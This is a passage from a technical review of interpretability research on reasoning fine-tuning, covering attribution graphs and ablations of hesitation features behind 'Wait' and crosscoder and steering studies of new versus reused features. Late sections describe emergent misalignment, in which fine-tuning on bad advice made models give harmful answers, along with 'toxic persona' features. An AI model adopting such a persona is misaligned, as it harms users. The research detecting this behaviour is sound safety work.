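To get a rough picture of the whole dictionary, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify 7,000 features, 250 from each layer of the adapter with an L0 of 1.4. They gave the model up to ten of each feature's strongest examples and the tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes.

| Class | Share | One feature in the class |
|---|---|---|
| General language | about 48% | Fires on pronoun pairs such as "he/him" |
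| Mathematics, science or code | 37% | Fires on sweet-smelling chemicals and promotes "odor" and "citrus" |
| Reasoning behaviour | 8.6% | Fires when a result contradicts the problem statement |
| No clear pattern | about 6% (the remainder) | – |

Some of the reasoning features promote words such as "Wait". Others fire on fixed phrases, such as "error-prone", or at a certain stage of an argument, as the contradiction feature does. Because so few adapter features are reasoning features, Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have worked more by adding technical knowledge than by building mechanisms specific to reasoning, though they call the count a rough proxy.

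Two choices in the set-up favour that conclusion. The training and example texts were all technical, so the features had plenty of technical content to respond to. GPT-5-mini was also instructed to count connecting words such as "therefore" as general language and set-up phrases such as "let x be" as mathematics. A feature that helps the model write longer chains of deductions could easily be classified as either.

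Even if every label were correct, the number of features in a class would not measure the class's effect. That depends on how often and how strongly each feature fires, and on what later layers do with its output. A hundred features for rare chemical terms might each change a word or two in a long answer, while a single feature that makes "Wait" the next word can lead the model to generate hundreds more tokens of reasoning.

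The count also depends on how finely the dictionary divides a concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Their features also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. A class can therefore look large because training split one function among many features.

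As a check, Hu and colleagues ran the same classification on MLP neurons and found that 3% were reasoning-specific in both the base and the fine-tuned model. The adapter's 8.6% is nearly three times as high, which suggests that adapters concentrate on what fine-tuning changed. The identical 3% figures are weaker evidence that fine-tuning changed little, since a neuron's output can change while the neuron stays in the same class.

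### A graph of the change

To find out which features produce a particular word, Hu and colleagues use an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of a model contribute to a single prediction. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues introduced, transcoder features replace the MLPs. The nodes are the active features, the tokens' embeddings, the scores of likely next tokens, and "error nodes" for what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. As with the direct connections between transcoder features, the strength of an edge is the first feature's activation times a weight. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 towards a second feature, the edge between them has a strength of 0.6. If an edge from a token's embedding adds 0.5, the second feature's total input is 1.1.

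The edges add up exactly because the method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the given text. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Their default settings typically remove 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

An ordinary attribution graph is meant to account for the whole prediction, including everything the base model contributes. The graphs of Hu and colleagues contain only token embeddings, adapter features and next-token scores. The base model's MLPs have no nodes, but the nodes can affect one another through them. If an adapter feature in layer 5 changes the input to the base MLP in layer 10, and that MLP's output then activates an adapter feature in layer 15, the graph has a single edge from the first feature to the second. This makes the graph much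 simpler, but it doesn't show the steps that the base model performs between nodes.

Base MLPs are not linear, so the researchers need a rule for tracing a contribution back through them. They use relevance propagation, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed at about the same time. In a gated neuron of the kind these models use, the output is

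$$g \cdot s(g) \cdot u,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's readings along its two input directions and $s(g)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The rule treats $s(g)$ as a constant. If $g = 2$, $s(g) = 0.88$ and $u = 3$, the neuron outputs about 5.3. Multiplying each reading by its gradient would credit both $g$ and $u$ with the full 5.3, twice what the neuron produced, so the rule gives each of them half.

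The approximation can be very good. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on a task in which GPT-2 Large has to work out who receives an object. They compared the estimated contributions of MLP outputs with the effects of actually swapping activations. The correlation was 0.956 with relevance propagation and 0.006 with the ordinary gradient method. The test doesn't cover edges between adapter features, but it makes relevance propagation a reasonable choice.

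Hu and colleagues' graphs need no error nodes because the replacement model generates the text, and the graphs explain that model's prediction. The explanation applies to DeepSeek's model only to the extent that the two models work in the same way.

### "Wait" after a correct answer

Their main example is a problem from the 2025 AIME competition, which asks for the sum of all bases $b$ above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$, these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since

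$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56,$$

$b + 7$ has to divide 56. That leaves 28 and 56 as its possible values, so the bases are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

The replacement model reached this answer after about 1,100 tokens. It wrote that the two bases are 21 and 49 and sum to 70. Its most likely next token was "Wait".

In the graph for that token, the largest contributions come from what Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features, which are adapter features whose decoder vectors promote backtracking words. The only other adapter features that feed into them are a few template features, which fire only on formatting tokens around the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest of their activation comes from the token embeddings through the base model, which fits earlier evidence that base models already represent backtracking. Earlier backtracking words in the response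 also contribute directly to the score for "Wait", probably because the base model tends to repeat patterns from the preceding text.

The token "70" does not contribute meaningfully, and the graph contains no adapter feature that checks the answer or represents doubt about it. The researchers found similar graphs when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse it. The features that fine-tuning added therefore seem to make "Wait" likely at certain points whether or not anything has gone wrong.

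These graphs could miss a step that checks the answer, so not finding one is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model might check the answer in its own MLPs, which have no nodes in the graphs. Attention could also do part of the check. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Their graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determines where the attention heads attend. Attribution graphs also normally show only active features. If some feature suppresses "Wait" once the model has verified an answer, its inactivity here would help explain why the model produces "Wait", but the graph would not show it.

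Other work suggests that "wait" has several functions. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts occurrences of the word by whether they come before or after the model's probability for its answer jumps. The word tends to extend or redirect the reasoning before the jump, while after it the model has generally reached its solution and is double-checking or summarising. The "Wait" after 70 seems to belong to the second group. The model could still do a check after such a "Wait", even if no check caused it to produce the word.

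*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) used a crosscoder to find features that make "wait" more or less likely. Intervening on some of them led the model to start over, recall earlier knowledge, express uncertainty or double-check. The model's state just before the word therefore contains information about what kind of reasoning comes next. This is consistent with the graphs, because some of that information may come from attention or from the base model's computation, which adapter features don't describe.

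### Removing and adding the features

A graph explains only one token in one text, so to test whether the same two groups of features control hesitation in general, Hu and colleagues searched the L0 1.4 adapter for every feature of either kind. They found 4,812 hesitation output features, which have "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most. They also found 811 template features, which have at least 80% of their strongest examples at the same position in the prompt's formatting or at the start of the response. Together these make up about 2.4% of the adapter's features.

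The researchers then removed the selected features from the adapter by setting their encoder and decoder weights to zero. In a second experiment, they removed all the other features instead, which amounts to adding the selected ones to the hybrid model. In both experiments, they had the resulting model write complete answers to benchmark problems and counted how often it used "wait".

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
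|---|---|
| Replacement model with the full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without hesitation and template features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid model | almost 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 8.2 |

Removing both groups also shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. At these rates, a typical response goes from about 43 uses of "wait" to about two.

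The additions show that the groups interact. If their effects added up, the hybrid with both would use "wait" about 1.7 times per 1,000 tokens, but the actual rate was almost five times that. This is consistent with the graph, which has edges from template features to hesitation features. Template features fire on the prompt, so attention has to carry their output to the later positions where hesitation features respond to it. Perhaps the template features signal that the model should reason at length, which would make the hesitation features fire more readily.

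The rate of 8.2 is higher than the full adapter's 5.5. When the researchers added about 5,000 more features that fire just before hesitation words, the rate fell back to the full adapter's level and response length did not change. They suggest that the extra features give the model other ways to continue, so it relies less on "wait".

As a control, the researchers removed or added random features. Even 50,000 of them, nearly nine times as many as in the selected set, had smaller effects than the selected set. This rules out that any large change to the adapter would have the same effects. However, many random features rarely fire or have little influence on the next word. A stricter control would use features that fire as often as the hesitation features and promote other common words, such as "so" or "then".

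### How far "necessary and sufficient" holds

Hu and colleagues call the two groups necessary and sufficient for producing hesitation words. The claim of necessity is partly true by construction. They chose the hesitation features because these promote words such as "wait", so removing them was bound to make "wait" less common, as the researchers acknowledge. The template features provide better evidence, because the researchers selected them by where they fire rather than by the words they promote, and removing them still cut the remaining rate from 1.5 to 0.5. The shorter responses are also informative, because length played no part in the selection.

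Two measures from circuit research make the claim more precise. Arora and colleagues define them, in simplified notation, as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the behaviour of interest, measured with only the selected components ($C$), with everything except them ($\bar C$), with all components ($M$) and with none ($\varnothing$). A perfect explanation has a faithfulness of 1, meaning that the selected components are enough, and a completeness of 0, meaning that nothing is left without them.

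Faithfulness and completeness can be calculated the same way for the adapter, with the hybrid model as the case without components. For the rate of "wait", faithfulness is 8.2 / 5.5, or about 1.5, and completeness is 0.5 / 5.5, or about 0.09. The selected features alone therefore produce more than the full effect, and very little of it remains without them. For length, the hybrid averages 1,200 tokens, so completeness is (3,500 − 1,200) / (7,800 − 1,200), or about 0.35. Other adapter features can still produce about a third of the extra length, so the two groups of selected features are much closer to necessary for "wait" than for long answers.

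The experiment shows only that the features are sufficient when the fine-tuned model's attention blocks and embeddings are in place. The template features seem to depend on attention to have any effect later in the text, and the base model's attention might not carry their output to the right positions. Adding the same features to the unmodified base model would test this, but Hu and colleagues report no such experiment. The additions may also include each layer's constant decoder bias, since the procedure as described zeroes only the weights of individual features. Random features had little effect under the same procedure, so the biases can't produce much hesitation without the right features. They may still contribute when those features are present.

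"Wait" is also only a rough sign of reconsidering, because a model can express doubt with different words or write "wait" without reconsidering. Hu and colleagues measured how the additions changed the hybrid's use of "wait" and the length of its responses, but they give no accuracy scores for these versions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model reasons better when it says "wait" more often.

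### Shorter answers and the real fine-tuned model

The removals cut response length by more than half on every benchmark, for example from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens on AMC23. Accuracy was unchanged on MATH500, AMC23 and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME25. Much of the hesitation therefore seems unnecessary on easier problems. AIME25 has the hardest mathematics of the four, so extra checking may well be more useful there. The drop is about 18 fewer correct answers out of 300, and a few of the benchmark's 30 problems could account for most of it.

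Shorter responses may also have helped the replacement model, which is prone to repetition, by giving it less time to start looping. If removing the features prevented some of these failures, scores could have stayed the same despite a small loss of reasoning ability. Reporting how often the shortened responses looped would help settle this.

DeepSeek's own model gives a more direct test, but it has no separate adapter features to delete. The researchers instead ran a negated copy of the selected features alongside each of its MLPs, so that each layer's MLP output became

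$$\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}^\ell(x) - c \sum_{i \in S} a_i^\ell(x)\, d_i^\ell ,$$

where $S$ is the set of hesitation and template features and $c$ controls how much of their contribution to subtract. If the adapter matched the change in the MLPs exactly, $c = 1$ would remove these features' contribution and leave the rest intact. In practice, it made the model's output incoherent. Hu and colleagues suspect that the features receive different inputs in DeepSeek's model from those they received during training.

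They therefore used $c = 0.5$. Responses again became shorter, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy than in the replacement model. The features evidently affect response length in the real model too, but they can't be exact parts of it that can be removed cleanly. Hu and colleagues describe the random-feature control only for the adapter experiments. Subtracting an equally large contribution from other features in DeepSeek's model would show how much of the shortening depends on which features are chosen.

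## New features or reused ones: what fine-tuning is found to change

Fine-tuning gave DeepSeek's model a habit of writing "Wait". In Hu and colleagues' graphs, features that fine-tuning added produce this habit, but much of the input to those features comes through the base model. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for fine-tuning in general. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning builds features the base model lacked, and the other is that it mainly changes when the model uses features it already had.

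### What each hypothesis predicts

Backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, takes at least two steps inside the model. Some layer has to represent a relevant fact along a direction in its activations, for instance that the last claim looks doubtful. Later layers then have to respond to that direction by making a word like "Wait" more likely. Fine-tuning could change either the representation or the response to it.

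Suppose both models represent doubt with a strength of 3 on the same text. The base model's later layers don't use this representation, while the fine-tuned model's later layers raise the score for "Wait" by 2 per unit of doubt, or 6 in total. A crosscoder trained on the doubt representation would class it as shared and miss the change. Suppose instead that both models' later layers would raise the score by 2 per unit, but only the fine-tuned model represents doubt on mathematical text. The crosscoder would probably report a new feature, although the base model's later layers could already respond to doubt by raising the score for "Wait".

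Two questions therefore matter, and their answers can come apart:

| Do base activations already vary along the direction? | Does adding it to the base model produce the behaviour? | What fine-tuning probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | When the model uses an existing feature |
| Yes | No | How later layers respond to an existing feature |
| No | Yes | What sets off a response the model already had |
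| No | No | Both the feature and the response |

A model-specific crosscoder feature is evidence only about whether the feature is new, and it is unreliable evidence because Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling can make a shared feature look specific to one model. A better test is to steer the base model with a direction found in the fine-tuned one, because this produces the behaviour only if the base model's own later layers can already use that direction.

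Steering results can mislead too. A vector that directly raises the output score for "Wait" will work in almost any model with the same vocabulary, so its success proves little. Failure is also ambiguous, because steering the base model may require adding several directions at once, or adding them at particular tokens.

### Backtracking: one failed test, two conclusions

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared three of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to their base models using crosscoders trained with an L1-type penalty. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and covered the middle layer. Half of the 400 million training tokens were reasoning text written by R1, and half were general text. The base and distilled models shared most features. Some of the features with much longer vectors in the distilled model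 fired where the model corrected itself, and others fired where it checked a calculation.

Features at the base model's end of the scale sometimes fired on reasoning text too. The researchers concluded that these features represented only the word "wait", partly because steering the base model with them did not make it correct itself more. By contrast, adding one feature's vector to the distilled model made it reason at great length about "What is 5-1?", and adding another made its reasoning quicker.

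Their ablation test is weaker evidence than it looks. They took features active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" or "However", switched off those with longer vectors in the distilled model, and measured the change in the scores for those words. The scores fell sharply in the distilled model and hardly changed in the base model. The selection rule alone would produce much of this contrast. If a feature fires at 5 and its vector has length 1 in the distilled model and 0.1 in the base model, switching it off removes a vector of length 5 from the distilled model and 0.5 from the base model. They also did not check for shrinkage or decoupling, and switching off a feature whose base vector had shrunk to zero could not affect the base model at all.

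Troitskii and colleagues also used an L1 crosscoder with 32,768 features, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait" as

$$\hat m_j = f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot \nabla_h M\right),$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's activation, $M$ is the total probability of the "wait" tokens and $\nabla_h M$ is its gradient with respect to the activation. The 50 features that most promoted "wait" included none that the crosscoder classed as base-only. More of the fine-tuned-only features appeared among the 50 that most suppressed it. Reasoning training may therefore teach a model when to stop reconsidering as well as when to start. The researchers advise readers to take the labels "with a grain of salt" because of the known artefacts.

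They steered only the reasoning model, so their interventions cannot distinguish new features from reused ones. The steering was also very strong. At the highest setting, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the activation, and many of the promoting features made the model repeat "wait" endlessly. On 100 mathematics problems, steering with each of three suppressing features for the first 100 tokens left accuracy close to the original 81%, while steering with a promoting feature reduced it to 61%. All four features made the answers longer.

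Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same two Llama models without training a sparse module. They had GPT-4o mark where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 of its own answers, then fed those answers to both models. At layer 10, they averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking event and subtracted the average over all the sentences:

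$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ before backtracking}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ overall}).$$

They calculated one such vector from each model. The two vectors point in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but neither had this effect on the base model.

The vector from the base model does not directly raise the next-token scores of "wait" or "but", so it must act through the reasoning model's later layers. It also had a much larger effect than several comparison vectors, including one for deductive steps. Ward, Lin and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant and that fine-tuning taught the model to use it as a cue for backtracking.

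Baek and Tegmark got the same negative result as Ward, Lin and colleagues when steering a base model, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions. Ward, Lin and colleagues have the better evidence because they also looked for the direction in the base model's activations. Their result belongs in the second row of the table above, where an old representation gets a new response. "Reuse" describes only the representation, because the base model did not have the response.

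The direction explains only part of backtracking. It is present in most of the reasoning model's text, including many places where the model does not backtrack, and adding it induces backtracking only at moderate strength. The researchers suspect that it is one of several cues. They also found that adding random noise to the reasoning model's activations made it produce "Wait" noticeably more often while its text stayed coherent. The model may simply have learned to reconsider when its activations are unusual, so any experiment that counts this word needs a random-vector control.

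### Knowing how and knowing when

A single direction may not be enough to make a base model reason. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model with a small set of directions and used the reasoning model to determine when to apply them.

They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its answers and trained SAEs with only 5 to 15 features on the averages. These features sorted the sentences into broad kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained one steering vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed.

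The base model then solved new problems with this help. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its SAE identified the kind of step and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activation. A small network set the strength. They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. Three of the pairs start from Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the easiest to compare. Their accuracy on MATH500 was:

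| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's own score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across all benchmarks, the steered base models recovered about 76% of the gap to models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but its individual results average about 8% for the four purely distilled models and reach about 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones.

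The averages exaggerate the contrast because the gaps between base and fine-tuned scores vary widely. On MATH500, reinforcement learning raised the smallest base model's score by only 9 points, whereas distillation raised Llama-3.1-8B's by 62. Among the three 32B models, which all have gaps of about 35 points, the contrast is smaller but still large.

The reasoning model also helps more than the word "when" suggests, because it reads every token and marks where the base model is about to diverge from it. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether this alone explained the gains by replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length, and accuracy fell below the base model's. Choosing the kind of step at random still recovered 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method on the same two model pairs. So up to about a third of the recovery did not depend on choosing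 the right kind of step.

The low recovery for distilled models is the best evidence in this literature that some fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. But the experiments tried to reproduce the behaviour with at most 15 vectors at one layer, and the researchers concede that better vectors might recover more. Recovery also rose with the size of the distilled model. They suggest that larger base models can already perform more of the steps that distillation teaches. If so, whether a mechanism counts as new is relative to the base model, not a property of the training method.

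Changes in output are similarly concentrated. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compares a small base model with a stronger reasoning model token by token, and attributes most of the gap to about 8% of tokens. These tend to come early, when the model is choosing an approach. Open-Reasoner-Zero's vectors likewise had to act on only 5% to 12% of tokens. The base model can evidently carry out most of the reasoning by itself, although the reasoning model's planning tokens may supply a plan that the base model would never have found.

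### How small can the change be?

If fine-tuning only redirects existing abilities, a very small change to the weights should be enough. Ward, Riechers and Shai tested this with rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible version of the method, in which the change to each weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = b\,a^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W x = (a \cdot x)\,b .$$

The update to each weight matrix reads the input $x$ along one direction, $a$, and writes along another, $b$, so one number, $a \cdot x$, fully describes its effect on each token. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has seven such matrices in each of its 64 layers, so 448 numbers per token describe the whole change. Training these updates on 1,000 of R1's reasoning examples raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning.

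Some of the 448 numbers are easy to interpret. One responds to "Wait", and another responds to position numbers in the names of molecules. A language model judged 22% of the 448 to have a single clear meaning. When the researchers trained an SAE on all 448 together, 62% of its features met that standard.

These results favour reuse, since training on 1,000 examples with less than 0.03% of the usual number of trained weights is unlikely to have given the model a new understanding of mathematics. New features are still possible, because a rank-1 update has the same form as a transcoder feature, with one direction to read and one to write. The method in effect adds 448 new features, and training determines what they are. The starting model was also instruction-tuned and already solved 83% of MATH500.

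The steering results were inconclusive. The researchers had to add the learned directions at more than 50 times their normal strength to see an effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait". Noise can also make a reasoning model do this, so the effect may have little to do with the particular directions.

In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) removed part of such an update. They trained LoRA updates on three small models, using solutions from teachers that ranged from long-winded reasoning models to terse ones. Updates learned from teachers that reasoned at length shared a group of about five to eight directions out of 16. Removing this group cut "wait" and similar words to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous level in all nine combinations of teacher and student. In many combinations, though, removing random directions of equal size reduced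 these words nearly as much.

The reverse experiment was less successful. When Kim and colleagues added the shared directions at double strength to a student that had learned short answers, it produced hesitation words early in its text but rarely finished a solution. None of their edits raised average accuracy on MATH500 above that of the untrained student. In models this small, distillation seems to have taught the style of long reasoning without much of the benefit, so a feature for that style could be new even if no reasoning ability is. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that many supposed reasoning features in SAEs respond to a few cue words inserted into ordinary text. This is a particular concern for Baek and Tegmark's features, because several were selected by the words that activated them.

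### Crosscoders on other kinds of training

Three crosscoder studies from 2026 extend the question beyond distilled reasoning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues) studies a model rewarded for calling external tools correctly. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* covers six algorithms that train a model on preferences between answers.

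| Study | Models compared | Sparsity rule | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Han and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, each with two fine-tuned versions | L1-type penalty | Switching features off in the fine-tuned model and on in the base model |
| Shportko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and its tool-using version | Top-k, with exclusive features fixed in advance | Steering the fine-tuned model |
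| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms* | Three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, each with six further-trained versions | Top-k, with 6% of features forced to be shared | None |

#### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Shi, Han and colleagues fine-tuned each model in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning trained one version to imitate a larger model's solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded the other for correct final answers. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features whose vectors were much longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original, and most of the top 50 appeared early in training and stayed. Reinforcement learning produced few such features, and the top 50 kept changing until late in training. A single crosscoder covering the original model and both fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

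This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion, but two aspects of the design could produce the same result even if the changes did not differ in kind. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 50 times higher, so those models may have changed more. Because of Complete Shrinkage, a model that changed more would appear to have more new features, even if it had only amplified old ones. The researchers did not apply Latent Scaling or any similar check.

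They then looked for features that explained why reinforcement learning on mathematics had unexpectedly improved answers to general science and common-sense questions too. They selected features that were more active in the fine-tuned model across five sets of questions that only the fine-tuned model answered correctly. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Switching these features off made the fine-tuned models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the answers.

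The second result comes from the kind of base-model test that would support reuse, but the choice of questions undermines it. The base model got all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance that changes its answers can only raise its score. On a question with four options, a model that abandons its wrong answer and picks randomly among the other three will be right a third of the time. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, the gains were 36% and 12.5%. The researchers tested no random features, so they cannot show that the selected ones did better than an arbitrary disturbance would. Some of the other gains, such as 56% on one set of science questions, are harder to explain by random guessing.

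#### Tool use

Shportko and colleagues used the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model. In their main steering experiment, amplifying one feature reserved for the tool-using model raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. An ordinary crosscoder raised the rate by 70 points but needed 33 features.

The feature responds to the markers and layout around a tool call. In the researchers' example, the prompt lists several tools but contains no clear request. Without steering, the model sensibly asks what the user wants, but with steering it invents a user who wants to split a list of numbers and calls a suitable tool. This call counts as correct because it names an available tool. The feature therefore controls whether the model makes a tool call, a much narrower ability than knowing when a tool would help.

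The design also can't show that the feature is new. The researchers fixed its base vector at zero length, so shrinkage is irrelevant and the feature's exclusivity is an assumption. Shared features also had a large effect, and 38 of them added 62.5 points. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the base model named a correct tool on 6.8% of prompts on average, up from zero, though never in the required format. They take this as a sign that the shared features hold part of the ability. They did not try to get tool calls from the base model by careful prompting, and they explicitly don't claim that it lacked the ability.

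#### Preference training

For preference training, the crosscoders were used to compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors and the angle between them. All six algorithms left most features shared but altered them differently. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, rotated many of the shared features. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines such comparisons with ordinary imitation, weakened many of them. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) kept a high share of features and made preferred answers easier to distinguish from rejected ones in the activations.

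These results suggest that, besides adding new features or reusing existing ones unchanged, fine-tuning may keep a feature but change its direction. The top-k rule avoids the L1 penalty's usual bias, but the design is still biased towards sharing, because it forces some features to be shared and its training loss rewards features that help reconstruct both models. Each prompt contributed only its final token, so the directions of rarely active features may also be poorly determined.

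The features could also have weakened because training damaged the model. After ORPO, the Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. Without a causal test, we can't tell whether the changed features caused this drop or merely accompanied it. The starting models had also already been instruction-tuned, so even a perfect measurement would describe a late adjustment rather than how a pretrained model becomes an assistant.

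### Broad chat training and narrow fine-tuning

New features are more likely to appear when a base model is first fine-tuned into an assistant. A base model rarely sees the template tokens that separate a user's message from the reply, so pretraining does little to teach it what they signal. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only features were barely detectable in the base model's activations, and many of them were active mainly on those tokens. They could still be old concepts used in new places, because Latent Scaling cannot detect that kind of reuse.

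Steering the base model could help show whether fine-tuning creates new features or reuses existing ones, but the main experiments on chat models don't use steering in a way that answers this. In Minder and colleagues' swapping test, the chat model's upper layers produced the output, so the test didn't show how the base model itself would respond. Aranguri and colleagues steered a base model with a diff-SAE feature, which moved one word of a refusal towards the chat model's choice. This effect is too small to show that the base model could already refuse.

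Narrow fine-tuning provides better evidence that models reuse existing features. A model trained on false baking advice must learn the false claim, but its base model already had concepts for ovens, temperatures and professional bakers. Steering that base model with the Delta-Crosscoder's baking feature was enough to make it endorse the claim. Reuse also fits emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical advice, for example, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This would be unlikely if the model had learned only new facts about medicine, but it could happen if training strengthened an existing tendency towards harmful answers.

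DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 samples is closer in breadth to chat training, and attempts to reproduce the result from the base model have failed most clearly here. Even in this case, Ward, Lin and colleagues found that a direction already present in the base model contributes to a response that appears only after fine-tuning.

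## Comparing models without training a new module

If fine-tuning mostly reuses the base model's existing features, a dictionary trained on the base model should describe much of the change, and researchers could avoid training a crosscoder or an adapter. Researchers can also work without a dictionary, either by comparing the two models' neurons directly or by giving both models' answers to a language model and asking how they differ.

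### Reusing a dictionary from the base model

A frozen dictionary is an SAE or transcoder that stays fixed while a researcher runs it on both models. Each feature keeps the same encoder and decoder vectors throughout, so the researcher has nothing to match and can simply measure how much more each feature fires after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_j\!\left(h^{\text{tuned}}(x_n)\right) - f_j\!\left(h^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)\right].$$

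OpenAI's researchers used this kind of ranking in 2025 to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They took an SAE trained before the harmful fine-tuning, ran the original and misaligned models on the same prompts, and ranked the features by how much their activation rose in the misaligned model. They treated the top-ranked features only as candidates, which they tested by steering the models with them. Several of the features that controlled misaligned answers represented characters with bad morals. The researchers called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature.

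*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researchers again found interpretable features for villains and gaslighting. About 0.5% of their SAEs' training data was misaligned text, which gave the SAEs an advantage over an off-the-shelf dictionary.

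The replication averaged the activation differences first and then projected the average onto the SAE's features, which can give a different ranking. Suppose a feature fires only when the activation's component along its direction exceeds 2. Fine-tuning raises that component from 0 to 1.5 on one text and leaves it at 3 on another. On average, the component rises by 0.75, so the projection would pick out the feature even though it fires as before.

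An attempt to repeat OpenAI's ranking on Gemma's base and chat models failed. One possible reason is that chat training changes many things at once, so no small group of features stands out. Another is that a dictionary trained on the base model may have few useful features for the template tokens, where many of the chat-specific features in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder are active.

### Similar activations, different features

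Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used frozen dictionaries to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model. Chopra started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and trained four copies, each on a different task. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. At layer 22 of 26, the cosine similarities between the models before and after training were:

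| Task | Training examples | Raw activations | SAE feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw activations hardly seem to change, but the list of active features changes a lot. Chopra found the same pattern with dictionaries of 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features (the table uses the largest). Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the model's representation, and that comparing raw activations hides these changes.

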